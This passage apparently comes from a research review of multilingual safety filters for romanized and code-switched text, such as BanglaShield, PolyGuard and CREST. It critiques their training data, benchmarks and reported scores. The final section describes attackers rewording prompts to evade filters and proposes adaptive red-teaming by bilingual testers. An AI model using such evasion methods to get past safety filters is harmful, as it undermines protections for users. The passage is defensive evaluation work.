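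A prompt's source also reveals a lot about its level. Three of the six collections contain no safe prompts. In the one based on Bangladeshi court records and news reports, 88 of the 108 test prompts are Severe, so a classifier that recognized the collection and labeled every prompt in it "Severe" would be right 81% of the time. BanglaShield was right 84.3% of the time in Bangla script, against 9.0% for the general models. Familiarity with the collection could explain most of this result, which Kabir and colleagues present as a success in recognizing local kinds of harm.

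BanglaShield's familiarity with the labels probably helped too. Kabir and colleagues used fixed rules to convert each collection's categories into the four levels, without reviewing individual prompts. In the XSafety collection, for example, prompts filed under insults all became Offensive and those under mental health all became Harmful. BanglaShield could learn these conventions from thousands of examples, while the general models received only the names of the levels. BanglaShield gave the expected level to 91.7% of the XSafety prompts in Bangla script, compared with 18.2% for the general models.

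Overall, BanglaShield beat the best general model by 43 to 46 points of macro-F1, depending on the form of the prompts. The version trained only on Bangla script scored just 39.4 on romanized prompts, but still beat five of the six general models. Much of the lead therefore seems to come from training on the same labels and sources used in the test. It would be fairer to compare BanglaShield with general models given the same training examples. A team could also measure how well BanglaShield detects harm in general by leaving one collection out of the training data and testing on it.

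### Making the training data

The same translation model romanized BanglaShield's training and test prompts, so the score of 84.4 may be too high for text from real users.

Kabir and colleagues made the code-switched prompts by word substitution, in which a program swaps some words for their translations. The method is cheap, and the original label should still apply. But the program can match a word with the wrong part of the translation and change the meaning. One published example is a harmless question about asking a seller for help, in which the program replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for". In another, it replaced the word for "discourage" with the Hindi word for "treatment". This turned a request about discouraging patients from treatment into a garbled question about treating them, which kept its Harmful label. A filter trained on many such examples would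 learn to flag harmless questions.

Kabir and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury, which found that artificial code-switched text improved models less than real code-switched text did. Random substitution can't reproduce a speaker's choice of which words to leave in English.

A language model can write more natural text, as the native speakers' ratings of GPT-5.2's mixed questions showed. It can also add slang and local references. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, used GPT-4o mini in this way for a filter that explains its verdicts. It translated English prompts into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian and wrote two more idiomatic versions of each translation. To measure how far a version had moved from the original English prompt, they translated it back into English and compared the embeddings of the two texts:

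| Similarity to the original | Difficulty | Enters training in |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | 0 | First pass |
| Above 0.70, up to 0.85 | 1 | Second pass |
| 0.70 or below | 2 | Third pass |

Gradually introducing harder prompts raised F1 by 1 to 2 points on three benchmarks. A team could grade romanized or code-switched prompts by similarity in the same way, but a low similarity may mean that a prompt is full of slang, that the translator misunderstood it, or that the rewriting lost the harmful request. The formula sets no lower limit on similarity, so a prompt that has lost its meaning counts as the hardest kind. Bilingual readers should therefore check the prompts with the lowest similarity before a team trains a filter on them.

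Text from real users contains the spellings and word choices people use, but it is harder to obtain and someone has to label it. Kumar and colleagues compared it with translated text when they trained PolyGuard. Their 1.91 million examples, in 17 languages, include about 1.47 million translations of an English safety dataset and 0.43 million exchanges from public chat logs. They trained each of three models on the translations alone, on the chat logs alone and on both. The table shows scores for the two larger models, with F1 in the first two score columns and recall on harmful texts in the third.

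| Model and training data | PolyGuard's own test | Other multilingual benchmarks | Other harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, translations | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat logs | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |
| Ministral 8B, translations | 84.3 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Ministral 8B, chat logs | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Ministral 8B, both | 83.4 | 73.9 | 77.3 |

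PolyGuard's own test consists of translations from the same English dataset as the translated training data. On that test, training on translations beat training on chat logs by about 20 points. On benchmarks from other sources, training on chat logs did as well or better, with less than a third as many examples. A team that used only the first test would have wrongly concluded that chat logs were worse training data. BanglaShield has so far been tested only on the same kind of data it was trained on.

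The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of natural writing, because the two kinds of data also cover different subjects. The most common harmful categories were non-violent crime and hate in the translated data, and sexual content and sex crimes in the chat logs. Recall on harmful texts can also rise because a model flags more texts overall, harmful or not. The smallest of the three models, with half a billion parameters, did worse on all three tests when trained on chat logs alone. Kumar and colleagues reasonably recommend using both kinds of data.

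They also tried removing poor translations from the training data, which helped one of the two models and hurt the other. A few poor translations may therefore do little damage if their labels are still correct. The labels may be a bigger problem. Human readers judged whether English prompts and replies, and their translations, were harmful. Their agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the majority verdict on a translation nearly always matched the verdict on its original, with an agreement of 0.94.

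These results suggest producing most romanized training data by machine, ideally with several converters to include different spellings, and adding a smaller set written by people. PolyGuard's chat logs may contain some romanized messages, but Kumar and colleagues don't mention any. Their scores for code-switched prompts come from models trained on both kinds of data, so the scores don't show whether the chat logs improved performance on those prompts.

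### Whether training in more languages is enough

*IndicGuard* is a good test of whether a team can train in more languages and skip the work of making data in every written form. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate an existing safety dataset into ten Indian languages, with about 25,000 training examples for each. They name code-mixing as one of the difficulties of moderating Indian languages, but the pipeline they describe has no step that romanizes or mixes the translations.

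In Kabir and colleagues' test, IndicGuard did about as well as PolyGuard on prompts in Bangla script and about as badly on romanized ones, even though Bangla isn't one of PolyGuard's 17 languages. The guards also differ in size and other training data, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, training on 25,000 examples in standard script didn't prepare IndicGuard for romanized text.

IndicGuard carried over to new languages. Its mean F1 for classifying prompts was 0.88 in its training languages, 0.84 in Nepali and 0.75 in Konkani. Nepali and Konkani are two of six languages it was not trained on, but both are usually written in Devanagari, which also appears in its Hindi and Marathi training data.

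Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard never flagged a safe prompt in XSTest, a set of English prompts that look dangerous, many of which are harmless. Their percentages don't support this. They report that the model flagged 58.44% of all the prompts and 58.57% of the unsafe ones, with an overall accuracy of 58.67%. If it flagged no safe prompts, these figures are consistent only if almost all the prompts counted as unsafe. With the usual 450 prompts, that would mean 449 unsafe prompts and one safe one. XSTest normally has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. With that split, the 263 prompts the model flagged would include at least 63 safe ones, a quarter of all the safe prompts.

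*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) grouped 100 languages by how similarly a multilingual encoder represents them, then trained a safety filter on 13 of them, with at least one from each group. The filter did almost as well in several languages whose scripts never appeared in its safety training as it did in English. The larger version's average F1 over six benchmarks was 86.3 in English, 85.0 in Georgian, 84.7 in Thai and 84.1 in Sinhala.

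This seems to contradict the BanglaShield experiment, where training in one script hardly helped with another. One possible reason is that CREST's encoder was trained on a good deal of ordinary Georgian and Thai text before its safety training, while MuRIL may have been trained on less romanized Bangla. CREST also had the easier task of choosing between two labels instead of four. Some of the benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so a filter can score well on them by flagging too much. JailbreakBench is more demanding because it has 100 harmless requests on the same subjects as its 100 harmful ones. If the test used both halves, a filter that flagged everything would score 66.7. CREST scored 78.1 in English and 68.6 in Thai, so the transfer to Thai looks much weaker on this benchmark.

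Nearly all of CREST's training and test data outside English was machine-translated, which Bansal and Mishra acknowledge as a limitation. The larger version scored only 56.8 on a benchmark of cultural harms that was not machine-translated, but 81.8 on another benchmark written for Indian languages. Bansal and Mishra describe no romanized training or test set, so an operator can't infer from CREST's success with Thai how it would handle Roman Urdu.

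For code-switching in standard scripts, the evidence is more encouraging. Yang and colleagues turned harmful English prompts from the MultiJail benchmark into mixtures of several languages and tested six filters, none of them apparently trained on such mixtures. The table shows F1 for four:

| Filter | Safety training data | English | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 30,000 English and 6,000 other examples, with explanations | 98.2 | 96.7 |
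| GuardReasoner | 127,000 English examples, with explanations | 95.4 | 93.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not known | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 30,000 English examples | 86.7 | 45.6 |

MrGuard and Aegis 2.0 use the same base model and English training prompts, yet their scores on mixed prompts differ by 51 points. MrGuard's 6,000 examples in other languages may have helped, but GuardReasoner did nearly as well with English data alone. Both MrGuard and GuardReasoner learned to write an explanation before giving a verdict, which may force a model to work out what a mixed sentence means. Writing the explanation also makes the filter slower than an encoder such as BanglaShield, which only computes four probabilities.

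CREST scored 92.5 to 93.2 on a similar set of mixed prompts without generating explanations, while PolyGuard scored 90.6. Better coverage of the separate languages might therefore be enough to fix a filter that fails on code-switched text, without code-switched training data. We would expect this if filters miss mixed prompts mainly because they are weak in one of the languages.

However, none of these scores comes with a false-positive rate, and MultiJail can't reliably supply one because 45 of its 315 prompts may be harmless. If Yang and colleagues counted all 315 as harmful, MrGuard's F1 of 98.2 in English means that it flagged about 304 of them, including at least 34 of those 45. If the 45 are in fact harmless, a filter that correctly let them through would have received a lower score.

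The filters compare as follows. The last column includes Kabir and colleagues' later tests of PolyGuard and IndicGuard.

| Filter | Code-switched or romanized text in safety training | Code-switched or romanized text in tests |
|---|---|---|
| BanglaShield | Both, made by machine | Both, made by the same methods |
| PolyGuard | None described, though the chat logs may contain some | Code-switched; romanized Bangla |
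| IndicGuard | None described | Code-switched and romanized Bangla |
| MrGuard | None described | Code-switched |
| CREST | None described | Code-switched |

Of these filters, only BanglaShield was deliberately trained on romanized text, and its evidence comes from one language and one method of romanizing it.

### What a convincing test would need

The most useful addition would be romanized text that people wrote themselves. A team could ask bilingual writers to type requests on their own phones, or use messages from users who have agreed to share them, and keep some writers out of the training data entirely. It could then train one version of the filter on machine-romanized text and another on the same number of human-written examples, and test each on both kinds. If the version trained on machine-romanized text scored 84 on machine-romanized prompts but 60 on human-written ones, it would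 have learned the converter's spellings better than the language. If it scored about 80 on both, machine conversion would be good enough for most purposes.

The test should also include a language whose romanized form was not in the filter's training data. For example, a team might train on Devanagari Hindi, romanized Hindi and Devanagari Marathi, then test on romanized Marathi. CREST's results show that training on Hindi can help with other Indian languages in their usual scripts. In one comparison, a version trained on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, while a version trained on Assamese scored 84.7. Nobody appears to have tested whether romanized text transfers this well. If it does, training on a few well-chosen languages could protect speakers of many others, including languages with little safety data in any script.

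Harmless prompts should come from the same sources as the harmful ones and resemble them in length and style. For a set like BanglaShield's, this means replacing most of the product complaints with questions about medicines, crime in the news or a friend's distress, in every written form. The team should report false alarms on these prompts separately.

Finally, attackers may change their wording once a filter blocks their usual one. Published attacks can't measure this, because their inventors designed them against older systems. On another multilingual attack, Yang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 77.1 to 8.7, while MrGuard's fell only from 96.5 to 92.4. MrGuard did well against a known attack, but nobody had adapted that attack to it. A stronger test would give bilingual testers access to the retrained filter and a fixed number of attempts per request. Other bilingual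 readers would then confirm that each successful version still asks for the same thing. The team could train on some of these successes but would need new testers for the next round, since the training data would then reflect the first group's habits.
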